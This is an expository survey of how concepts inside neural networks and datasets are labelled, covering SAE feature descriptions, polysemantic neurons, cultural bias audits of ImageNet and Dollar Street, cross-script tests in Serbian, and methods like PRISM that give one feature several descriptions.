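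A version that takes less computation divides the ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. An excellent score of .95 for "plural nouns" would fall below .01. That seems too harsh, because it penalizes real duplicates as much as careless labels, and anyone could avoid the penalty by changing a word in the label.

McCann generated no new labels and applied neither score to a model. The prediction that automated descriptions collide more than human ones is also untested. It is based on the fact that language models are shown less of each feature's activity and their descriptions are written to satisfy a judge. However, a language model can write a long description as easily as a short one, and the human labels were too short.

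### Do single neurons mix concepts?

All of these labels are for SAE features, because the superposition account made labeling neurons look hopeless. On that account, two concepts that rarely occur in the same text can share neurons with little interference. Which concepts share a neuron is then close to arbitrary, since many other arrangements would have worked as well, and an accurate label for the neuron would be a list of unrelated things.

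Cammarata, who helped collect the early evidence for this account, now thinks that evidence was misread. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the classifier with standard later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each kind.

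By one estimate, about 90% of neuron poles in language models have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both models and tools have changed since then, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from changes in the networks and how much from changes in how people interpret them.

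Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's response extends to related inputs during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Names for household containers seem to have spread in much the same way. Someone who had watched the neuron develop would say it has one function, though it would look polysemantic to anyone who saw only the first and last steps. English has no word for that function, but a sentence about the neuron's history explains it.

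Tigges and colleagues used language-model agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and write a description of each. A judge who had read a description could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. McCann criticises this kind of score, and a description of a whole family of neurons might do nearly as well. Two other results are harder to get from a vague description. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with word-by-word predictions from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also let a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

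In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic explain that a neuron in a language model affects the rest of the network in only one way. It adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its current activity, to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read and add to. A neuron can therefore fire for different reasons and still make the same contribution every time, apart from its strength and sign.

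They turned these contributions into words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. Their finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once depends on these estimates. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so a name that fits at one layer should usually fit at another.

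Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that the lens averages over many positions in many texts, some of which add a lot of noise, and they offer a version that discards the worst of them. Removing noise won't fix a more basic limit for naming, because the lens always produces a list of words. A neuron that contributes a concept with no word would show up as a scatter of loosely related words, or as noise.

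A neuron with mixed inputs and a single output may need two labels. The "John" neuron needs a short label for its effect on the output and a longer one for the inputs that activate it. An auditor would use the first to find out why the model wrote "John" and the second to find text about passwords. Part 2 gives some idea of how useful such labels are in practice. Neurons that the researchers picked by their inputs, descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

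Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one word could require reading more labels than anyone could manage. inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest needs about 286,000. In the same post, inneratom-ai announces a labelling study to test the 90% claim, which so far rests on preliminary audits by the people who make it.

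In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Linsefors doesn't expect the neurons to do the same, because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, people could name neurons directly but would still need something like an SAE to name the contents of the residual stream.

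It is also unclear whether each item an SAE finds there can have a single name. An SAE feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and most researchers assume that moving further along it means more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two directions that each steered the model towards their own task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated task. Because Hewitt built these directions on purpose, they show that networks can respond this way but are little evidence of how often the directions that SAEs find do the same. If some do, their names would have to specify the strength at which they apply.

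### Noise, a poor description or a concept without a name

A feature that is hard to label may be noise, may have a name that nobody has thought of, or may track something that has no name. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for diagnosing such failures and gave it to three interpretability researchers. For each of 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9b, the tool showed 20 texts that activated the feature and descriptions by three language models. Each researcher sorted about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

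| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noise: no shared pattern in the texts | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Description missed a topic, tone or other context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Description missed a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts' totals for noise are close, at 43–46% of all features, but the figure is less reliable than it looks. Only 18–24% of the features they sorted by hand were noise, though that isn't a fair estimate either, because the tool deliberately showed them ambiguous cases. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones, the experts' own labels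 scored .60 to .65 and the classifier's .23 to .29. They conclude that the method can identify noise as the main problem but can't be trusted on individual features.

Automatic scores were worse at detecting noise. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score alone, they classified 58% of the noisy ones in the reference set as well explained. Some failures appear only when features are compared. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired on "state". Each had a reasonable description, but comparing them showed that the first covered every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary exception.

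The tool has no verdict for a real concept without a name. If an expert looked at 20 texts and saw no pattern, the feature was recorded as noise or, at best, as something the descriptions had missed. In one case, an expert read the suggested description "missing", found few texts that fitted it, and rejected it. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases like "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The word may have helped the expert see a real pattern, but Kim and colleagues suspect that it swayed the expert's judgment. They recommend that people look at the texts before they read any description.

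Another way to check a feature is to look at its effect instead of the texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated from a model's weights which words each feature pushes the model towards. They called a feature semantic if its top ten words were similar in both spelling and embedding and the push was concentrated on few words. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met this definition.

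The three quarters that failed aren't necessarily meaningless, because Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each of the three measures at the median for one layer, so at most half the features in that layer could have passed, whatever they were like. Their evidence for the features that passed is better. They switched off 100 of these per layer and compared each with a feature of similar strength that had failed. In 88–100% of the pairs, switching off the feature that passed changed the model's tendency to produce the associated word more.

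A feature can fail this test and still be useful. Some features may direct attention by affecting which earlier words the model uses, and these have a function but no subject matter to name. A feature that represents an unnamed concept could also fail, because if the concept shows up in many words that look nothing alike, the feature's top ten words won't be similar in spelling.

Researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on words to tell an unnamed concept from noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* lists three things to ask for when someone claims to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. Only interpretation seems to require a description, and examples can replace one, as the ten images did when Laina and colleagues tested people on clusters.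 Where people can't see the pattern, researchers can test whether a second network learns it from examples, as the student networks did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Combined with McCann's score, these checks give a rough set of expectations.

| Test | Noise | Poor description | Unnamed concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or a second network recognise new examples after seeing old ones | No | Yes | Yes |
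| Switching the feature off has a consistent effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some short description separates it from similar features | No | Yes | No |

The last row can never be settled for good, because a short description may exist that nobody has thought of yet. The row on recognition also needs a control. McCann cites a finding that SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on networks that have learned. Texts have patterns of their own, and a random network preserves some of them. A feature that people can recognise is therefore better evidence of a learned concept if people are clearly worse at recognising features from an untrained copy of the same network.

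## Audits of labels for cultural bias

A label can fit every example its author looked at and still fail on the same kind of thing in another country or language. Audits have found cultural bias from four sources: the list of permitted labels, the people who apply them, the photographs gathered for each label, and the language model that writes automated descriptions of features. Fixing one source often leaves the others unchanged.

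### How ImageNet labelled people

Most research with ImageNet uses a subset of 1,000 classes, but the full collection has about 14.2 million images under 21,841 labels, 2,832 of which describe people. Its builders searched the web for each WordNet label, then paid online workers to confirm which results showed the thing named. Only about one search result in ten was right, so the accuracy of the collection depended heavily on the workers' judgments.

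In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention to the results. Their *Excavating AI* describes a photograph of a smiling woman in a bikini labeled "slattern" and one of a young man drinking beer labeled "alcoholic". They also built ImageNet Roulette, a program that found the faces in people's photographs and gave each one the closest label. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some people got "woman" or "person", others got labels like "microeconomist", and many got racist ones. Because the program always picked the closest label, it sometimes picked one that no photograph could justify, such as "microeconomist".

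They objected to more than the offensive words. They argued that no set of labels for people is neutral, because someone has to decide which kinds of people there are and what each kind looks like. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls this way of classifying people "unscientific at best, and deeply harmful at worst".

A group that included some of ImageNet's creators had already begun its own review in 2018, described in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). First, 12 graduate students from four countries marked every "person" label as offensive, sensitive or safe. Sensitive labels, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", aren't insults but could cause offence if a program applied them wrongly. Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each safe label brings an image to mind, and the researchers flagged those that averaged below 4.

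| | Labels | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All "person" labels | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

They planned to delete the offensive and sensitive labels and advised against training models on those that are hard to picture. These two steps leave about 6% of the original list.

### What the removal repaired

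Deleting a label such as "slattern" from a collection stops models from learning it there, but doesn't change the photographs under the remaining labels. Search engines favour the most distinctive pictures, so a search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and photographs under the surviving label "mother" mostly show women holding children. Yang and colleagues checked 100 photographs for each of 139 surviving labels. On average, only 6.2% of the photographs showed people with dark skin, compared with 66.4% for "rapper".

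Their remedy was a tool that drops photographs of over-represented groups until those left under a label have the mix that the user wants. The tool can't add photographs that were never collected.

The filtering also depended on who did the rating. "Bridegroom" got a perfect 5, although the researchers describe the imagery it evokes as highly culturally biased. "Cotter", a Scottish word for a kind of peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36, apparently because few raters knew the rarer word. A label familiar only outside the raters' culture would probably fail for the same reason, so the filter may remove labels for unfamiliar ways of life along with those that really are hard to picture.

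A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a label is sound. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe labels, and it recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89% of the time. The label was easy to recognise because the search engines had returned images of ancient artefacts, which some workers had accepted and which look nothing like the photographs of people.

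The review changed nothing for most users, because the popular 1,000-class version has only three "person" classes (ballplayer, scuba diver and bridegroom), and all three passed. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals in a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems.

### Soap, cheese and household income

Household objects are a simpler case because people agree on what to call a bar of soap. In February 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They used Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of household item from 264 homes, and counted a result as correct if a person judged that any of the system's top five predictions matched the label.

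Every system was less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. It was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Microsoft's system labeled soap in a Nepalese home as food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich.

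Some objects look different in poorer homes, and others appear in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The usual training collections contain few such scenes. When DeVries and colleagues traced the locations of photographs in three of them, they found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for the number of people who live there. (The people who judged the guesses all lived in the United States, so the audit could have a slant of its own. The researchers think the effect was very small.)

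### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later models recognise more of these objects, but the gap remains. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a Meta model that learned from photographs without labels and did 31.7% worse on low-income households than on high-income ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 23% gap for that model's successor. The two figures may not be comparable, because the papers report different gaps between Europe and Africa for the older model, 25.7% in the earlier paper and just over 17% in the later one. The later paper reports just over 14% for the new model, so by its figures the regional gap narrowed by only about three points.

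*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a Google model similar to CLIP, trained on captions in many languages. One version classified 55.2% of Dollar Street photographs correctly, up from 52.1% for its predecessor of the same size. The gap between income levels showed little or no improvement, remaining at about 28 to 33 points. *STAMP* (2026) compared many models on a smaller set of 1,600 photographs and found that better models improved for every income group but gained more on richer homes. The households in that set had incomes of at least $210 a month, so the poorest weren't included. These tests cover models that specialise in images, and large chat models that also read images may do better.

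Collecting more data helps less if a filter then removes the unusual photographs. Developers often clean web data by keeping only the image-caption pairs that CLIP scores as a good match. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), this filter reduced errors on tests centred on Western images but increased them on tests built from Dollar Street, in one case from about 61% to 67%. A likely reason is that CLIP gives low scores to the kinds of photograph that its own training captions covered badly, so the filter removes many of them and the next model learns them badly too.

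### When the test has the wrong labels

Some of the measured gap may come from how the tests translate labels. To score an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street, researchers first have to translate Dollar Street's labels into ImageNet's. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) lists such translations, including "bed" to "day bed", "soap for hands and body" to "soap dispenser" and "light sources" to "table lamp". The model's answer for a photograph of an oil lamp then counts as correct only if it is "table lamp". Models are likely to lose more points on photographs from poorer homes, since fewer of those homes have the object that ImageNet names.

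In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar mismatches in Dollar Street's own labels. They used language models to name the object in each photograph and compare that name with the label. The name and label differed in 38.25% of cases on average. For example, the label "bed" covered a straw mat, and "toothpaste" covered charcoal that a household in Malawi used to clean teeth. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because a mat that someone sleeps on is a bed in one reasonable sense. The models may also have misnamed some objects, though the researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand.

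They then took the 100 objects that turned up least often, such as the calabash and the earthen pot, and searched for them in the label lists of seven image collections. Open Images, with almost 20,000 labels, had 61 of them. ImageNet's 1,000 classes had eight and Dollar Street's list had five, though all 100 objects appear in Dollar Street's photographs. GeoDE, a collection built for geographic variety, had none, because it has only 40 labels. A collection can therefore gather photographs from all over the world and still have no label for much of what they show. (Thirty-four of the objects were on none of the lists, though some may be there under another name.)

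Nwatu and colleagues labelled objects by their function, so that "bed" became an "object that provides a place to sleep". They measured recall, the share of the correct photographs that a search finds. Using these descriptions instead of names shrank the gap in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2.

However, overall recall fell. For example, a search for an object that cleans dishes brought up crockery and cutlery. A gap can also shrink because results for richer homes get worse, so a smaller gap alone doesn't mean that anyone is better off. Combining the object's name with a description of its use, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better, clearly raising recall for poorer homes and lowering it slightly for richer ones.

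### One language in two scripts

Bias can also enter through automated descriptions of features, because the describing model writes them from a limited set of examples. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether such descriptions hold in other languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without loss. A sentence can therefore change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

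Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Every sentence also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each.

The first question was how far two texts activate the same features. For sets of active features A and B, the Jaccard similarity is

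J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for at least one. If one text activates four features, another activates three, and two of these are the same, the similarity is 2/5, or .4.

| What differs between the two texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Script only | .73 |
| Wording only | .63 |
| Language only | .50 |
| Script, wording and language | .39 |
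| Script, wording, language and meaning | .13 |

Feature overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase was three times that between unrelated sentences, peaking at .57 in the lower-middle layers. A sentence and its paraphrase in another language share only their meaning, so many features seem to follow meaning across languages.

Karne then tested whether individual features matched their descriptions. The test included features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose descriptions were about content, such as "political leaders", rather than spelling or language. Claude Sonnet had written the descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. If "political leaders" is accurate, the feature should also be active when the same sentence appears in Serbian. The table shows how often features were not active for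 the Serbian sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed an average of 30.1% of the time in Serbian, about four times the English rate. At layer 16, the Serbian rate was 1.4 times the English rate. One feature described as "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

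The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne selected features that were active for the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. This made them more likely to be active for rewordings in those languages than for Serbian text. The comparison between Serbian's two scripts is fairer, because Karne used neither to select features. The miss rate was up to 1.35 times higher in Cyrillic, and the difference can't come from meaning or wording. Cyrillic text breaks into more tokens, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

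Karne thinks the most likely cause is how often the model saw each kind of text. English makes up 40–45% of recent web pages in a large public archive, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order.

Much of the error is in the label. Such features respond to their topic more reliably in English than in Serbian. The description "political leaders" omits this limit, so it is wrong about the feature's range even if it is right about the topic. When Karne checked some of the features that had failed to respond in Serbian, their descriptions mostly fitted the examples that activated them most strongly. Testing a description only on more English text will not reveal the error. The overlap between whole sets of features makes it unlikely that the model fails to understand Serbian. A more general feature may be active in place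 of the one that does not respond.

But a better label wouldn't make the feature detect more. Karne also attributes the failure to the features rather than to the models that described them, because descriptions by Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet gave almost the same ratio between the scripts. Including features whose descriptions were about spelling or language also barely changed the miss rates. The rates therefore measure how features behave, and the label is faulty because it hides this behaviour. Someone who wants to detect violent content in Serbian needs a better detector, and an exact label would at least make that clear.

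Karne's study has other limitations. It counted a feature as active only if it was active at the last token, so a feature that responded only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. Serbian and Russian are related languages, and the test of descriptions covered only Gemma models. Karne suggests giving the model that writes the descriptions examples in several languages, but hasn't tested this.

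### The describing model's own defaults

A describing model could also add its own slant, even if its examples were balanced. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked one Gemini model for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, naming one of five countries in some prompts and no country in others. They then compared the embeddings of the metaphors. The metaphors written without a country were closer to the American ones than to another country's in six of 20 comparisons and closer to the other country's in two, with no clear difference in the remaining 12. This is a partial lean towards the United States. However, writing metaphors differs greatly from describing features, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same lean appears in feature descriptions.

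In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a stronger lean in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model creative writing prompts with no cultural cues and compared its internal activity with a typical pattern for each of 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of the responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. The method assigns every response to a country, even a story with nothing national about it, so the 60% total may overstate the lean.

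### Features that respond to one culture

To build those patterns, Khanuja and colleagues searched for SAE features that respond to some cultures more than others. They collected 4,334 statements about customs, food and institutions, each with a country label. For each feature they calculated the mutual information between its activity A and the country C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

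Mutual information measures how much a feature's activity reveals about a statement's country. If two countries have equally many statements, a feature active for 80% of one country's statements and 20% of the other's carries about 0.28 bits, while a feature active for half of each carries none.

The most informative features included one for olives and olive oil, which Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared, and one for tea, which was active for 18 of the 22 countries. Others responded mainly to a single country, such as one for Indian food and institutions. The feature names are automated descriptions from Neuronpedia, so Karne's warning applies to them too, and a feature called "tea" may respond to tea mainly in English sentences.

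Other researchers have tested whether such units affect a model's answers. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found culture-selective features that stayed active when they reworded the text. Switching these features off made the model worse at tasks that depend on culture. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for single neurons, across 25 cultural groups and three models that read images. Removing the neurons sensitive to one culture hurt performance mostly on that culture, while removing random neurons had little effect.

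*The Culture Within* (2026) examined how models respond when a prompt states a norm that conflicts with those of the country it mentions, and whether a few features determine if the model resists. In Qwen, a few features predicted this well. In Llama and Gemma, the best single feature scored only .62 and .66, against .78 and .83 for the model's full internal state. Changing the features affected the responses far less than their predictive power would suggest. So a feature that is active whenever a culture comes up may accompany the model's response without causing it.

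These searches are also limited by their lists of labels. Khanuja and colleagues use countries as a stand-in for cultures, and acknowledge that this hides differences within each country. They kept only countries with at least 500 statements in an existing collection. The resulting list has separate entries for England, Scotland and the United Kingdom, but only one for India, and none for any country in South America or sub-Saharan Africa. Mutual information can only find features that separate the groups on the list. A feature for a custom that several countries share equally would score low, however important the custom is to the people who follow it, and the method would label a feature for a Tamil custom as Indian. The method would work with regions or communities instead if someone collected statements for them.

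Still, the results suggest that models often contain more information about a culture than appears in their default output. Khanuja and colleagues strengthened a country's features in Gemma-2-9B while it generated text. Two language models used as judges rated the result more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the ordinary output more faithful in 24%, even though the prompt for the ordinary output named the country. For Thailand, the strengthened version won 19 of 25 comparisons. Ratings from people in those countries would have been stronger evidence, because a language model might give a stereotype a high rating.

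### Correctable errors and the choice of categories

Many of these biases are errors that better data or labels can reduce. The family in Nepal and the engineers at Microsoft would agree that the object in the photograph is soap, so the label "cheese" is wrong. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* found that retraining only the last layer of a network on more representative photographs narrowed the geographic gap. Since the earlier layers stayed the same, they must already have separated many of the objects that the network was mislabelling.

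The argument that no label set is neutral is strongest for labels that describe people. A camera can't detect philanthropy, so the mistake is to use "philanthropist" as an image label at all, and more photographs won't correct it. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They point out that calling a word "safe" means only that it isn't offensive, and they question whether even "bridegroom" and "basketball player" should remain as labels.

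The argument also applies to objects, though it is weaker there. A straw mat can be labelled "mat", "bed" or "object that provides a place to sleep". All three labels are true, but searching for each one returns different photographs. English, Spanish and Mandarin speakers divide up household containers differently, and none of them is wrong. Labelling objects by function still requires someone to choose the categories. Nwatu and colleagues took their broad categories, such as cooking and healing, from one anthropologist's list of human universals.

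Some sets of labels are still better than others, even if none is neutral. A list without slurs is better by almost anyone's standard, and one with both "charcoal" and "toothpaste" describes more homes correctly than one with only "toothpaste". The two views conflict mainly over whether the work is finished once the errors are gone. Crawford and Paglen have the better case here, and the tool for rebalancing ImageNet is evidence for their view. It needs a target mix for each label, and its designers let users choose it because equal numbers of men and women suit some purposes and the real proportions in an occupation suit others.

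## Trials of one-to-many mappings

A list that allows only one label per thing can record just one of the three true labels for a straw mat. One-to-many mapping replaces the list with weighted links. A word can link to several learned concepts, a feature can have several descriptions, and an item can keep separate labels for each group of people. The table below shows all three cases, with invented weights.

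| Entry | Linked to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The word "crane" | Cluster of wading birds | .30 |
| | Cluster of construction machines | .70 |
| A feature in a language model | "Legal clauses" | .60 |
| | "Medical scans" | .40 |
| Photograph of a bride in red, raters who know the custom | "Wedding" | 1.00 |
| | "Festival" | 0 |
| The same photograph, other raters | "Wedding" | .14 |
| | "Festival" | .86 |

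The word's weight for a concept is how often people use the word for that concept. The feature's weight for a description is the share of its strong responses that fit the description, and the photograph's weight for a label is the share of the group that chose that label.

With the table, context can change the answer, whereas a dictionary with one entry for "crane" would return the machine every time. Suppose "nest" is 20 times as likely to appear near "crane" when it means the bird as when it means the machine. When "nest" appears, multiplying the bird's weight of .30 by 20 and the machine's weight of .70 by 1 gives 6 and .7, so the bird's weight rises to 6/6.7, or about .90.

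### Splitting a word into senses

Computer scientists have been building the word-to-concept part of such a table since the 1990s. Word-sense induction finds a word's senses without a dictionary, by clustering the texts in which the word occurs. Uses of "bank" near "money" and "deposit" form one cluster, and those near "river" and "shore" form another. In 2010, Joseph Reisinger and Raymond Mooney gave each word one embedding per cluster instead of a single average over all its senses. These multi-prototype embeddings improved models of word meaning.

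Thomason and Mooney (2017), in *Multi-Modal Word Synset Induction*, added photographs, and also links in the other direction, from one concept to several words. A synset is a set of word senses that share a meaning, such as "bank" and "depository financial institution". The researchers took 8,426 noun phrases from ImageNet, of which about 22% had several meanings and 60% had synonyms. They paired each photograph with text from web pages that showed it, and measured how far apart two such pairs were:

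distance = α × visual distance + (1 − α) × text distance

With α at .5, pictures and text count equally. For each phrase, the method divided the pairs into k clusters, one per sense. It chose the smallest k for which going from k − 1 to k clusters made the clusters tighter by more than chance would. It then merged the most similar senses of different phrases into synsets.

Photographs alone produced too many synsets and text alone too few, while combining them produced a number in between. Online workers called the synsets from the combined method sensible about 84% as often as ImageNet's own. ImageNet also makes some distinctions that people can't see, such as between Croatians and Ukrainians. The automatic method put the phrases for people into one large synset.

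Thomason and Mooney's choices helped determine the number of senses. They required at least 20 pairs for every sense, allowed at most 32 senses per synset, and set the total number of synsets from the ratio in a separate part of ImageNet. They also divided each phrase's photographs evenly among its meanings, although they note that the fruit is normally the dominant meaning of "kiwi". On ordinary web data, a rare sense could easily fall below the 20-pair minimum and be merged into a common one, which is the error the method is supposed to prevent.

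### Invented words for one category or two

Splitting a word assumes that its senses are easier to learn apart than together. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) gives some evidence for this. Simple learners received photographs from ten everyday categories, paired with words invented by Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". Meta's image model DINOv2 had already turned the photographs into embeddings. The learners never processed the words as language, so the spelling could not provide clues.

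In each round, a learner saw five photographs for each of three words, then had to name new photographs. A word covered either one category, such as frogs, or two. In a second task, the learner had to find a photograph that matched a given word among ten, where the wrong ones looked similar to the right ones. One learner stored only the average embedding of a word's examples, and another stored every example.

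| What each word covered | Naming, average stored | Naming, examples stored | Finding, average stored | Finding, examples stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 94.3% | 93.2% | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Two that look similar | 84.7% | 83.3% | 30.6% | 38.0% |
| Two that look fairly different | 65.4% | 65.0% | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Two that look very different | 53.0% | 52.9% | 30.4% | 35.2% |

Guessing would name a third of the photographs correctly, so the 53% result for very different categories is well above chance, although Vera describes it as approaching chance.

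An average represents two distant categories poorly because it lies between them, as CLIP's embedding for "crane" may do. Storing every example helped with finding photographs but not with naming them, although avoiding the average might have been expected to help most with very different categories. The shortage of examples may be one reason, since five photographs spread over two categories leave at least one category with two or fewer. The shortage also makes the drop from one category to two hard to interpret, though it doesn't affect the comparison between similar and different pairs. Vera also built a learner that kept several averages per word, which was the design closest to a table of links, but gives no scores for it.

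A second experiment separated visual similarity from similarity in meaning. Vera took 100 pairs from a larger set of 100 categories, measuring visual similarity with DINOv2 embeddings and similarity in meaning by distance in WordNet. One word covered both categories in a pair and competed with two words that each covered a single category.

| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar appearance** | 87.6% | 87.7% |
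| **Different appearance** | 82.4% | 82.2% |

Appearance made a difference of about five points, and meaning made none. The gap is small because the pairs came from the middle of the range instead of its extremes. When a word like "refrigerator" covers both a steel cabinet and a clay pot, which have the same use but look different, it should be harder for an image model to learn than a word for either object. Linking the word to two concepts would make it easier to learn, but the person who sets up the table has to know that the word needs splitting. These learners received no hint that a word covered two categories.

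### Five descriptions for one feature

The second form of the remedy gives several descriptions to a feature that responds to several things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, calls a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activity affects the model's behaviour on both. Most methods that give a feature several descriptions check only the first condition.

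The best documented of these methods is PRISM, from Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. It works on neurons and on SAE features, in five steps:

1. Run a large collection of web texts through the model and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the feature's activity. Taking only the very strongest would favour whichever concept activates the feature most.
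2. Turn the excerpts into embeddings and divide them into five clusters (k = 5).
3. Show a language model the 20 most active excerpts from each cluster, with the most active words marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.
4. Score each description. A language model writes ten texts that fit it, and the score is the chance that one of these activates the feature more than a random text does. A useless description gets about .5.
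5. Measure how similar the five descriptions are to one another. Low similarity suggests a polysemantic feature.

One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, was previously listed as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM produced three descriptions of it, one about quantities and time periods, one about personal experiences or opinions, and one about "a" or "an" before certain nouns. Each scored .98 or .99. The descriptions may overlap, since a sentence like "I waited an hour" fits all of them. The high scores show that each description predicts the neuron's activity, but not that the neuron has three separate meanings.

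Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with two methods that write one description per feature, on about 60 features from each of four sources.

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE | Gemma 2 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Explain (one description) | .64 | – | – | – |
| Output-Centric (one description) | – | .55 | .57 | .58 |
| PRISM, average of five | .65 | .52 | .51 | .43 |
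| PRISM, best of five | .85 | .71 | .57 | .54 |

On neurons, PRISM's best description clearly scores higher than a single description. On SAE features, it ties in one case and scores slightly lower in the other. PRISM's descriptions score higher on average than a single description only on GPT-2 XL, by 0.01.

The case for giving each concept several descriptions depends on their average score, which measures how good they are as a set. A high best score shows only that at least one description is good, and keeping only that one would produce a dictionary again, with one description per concept.

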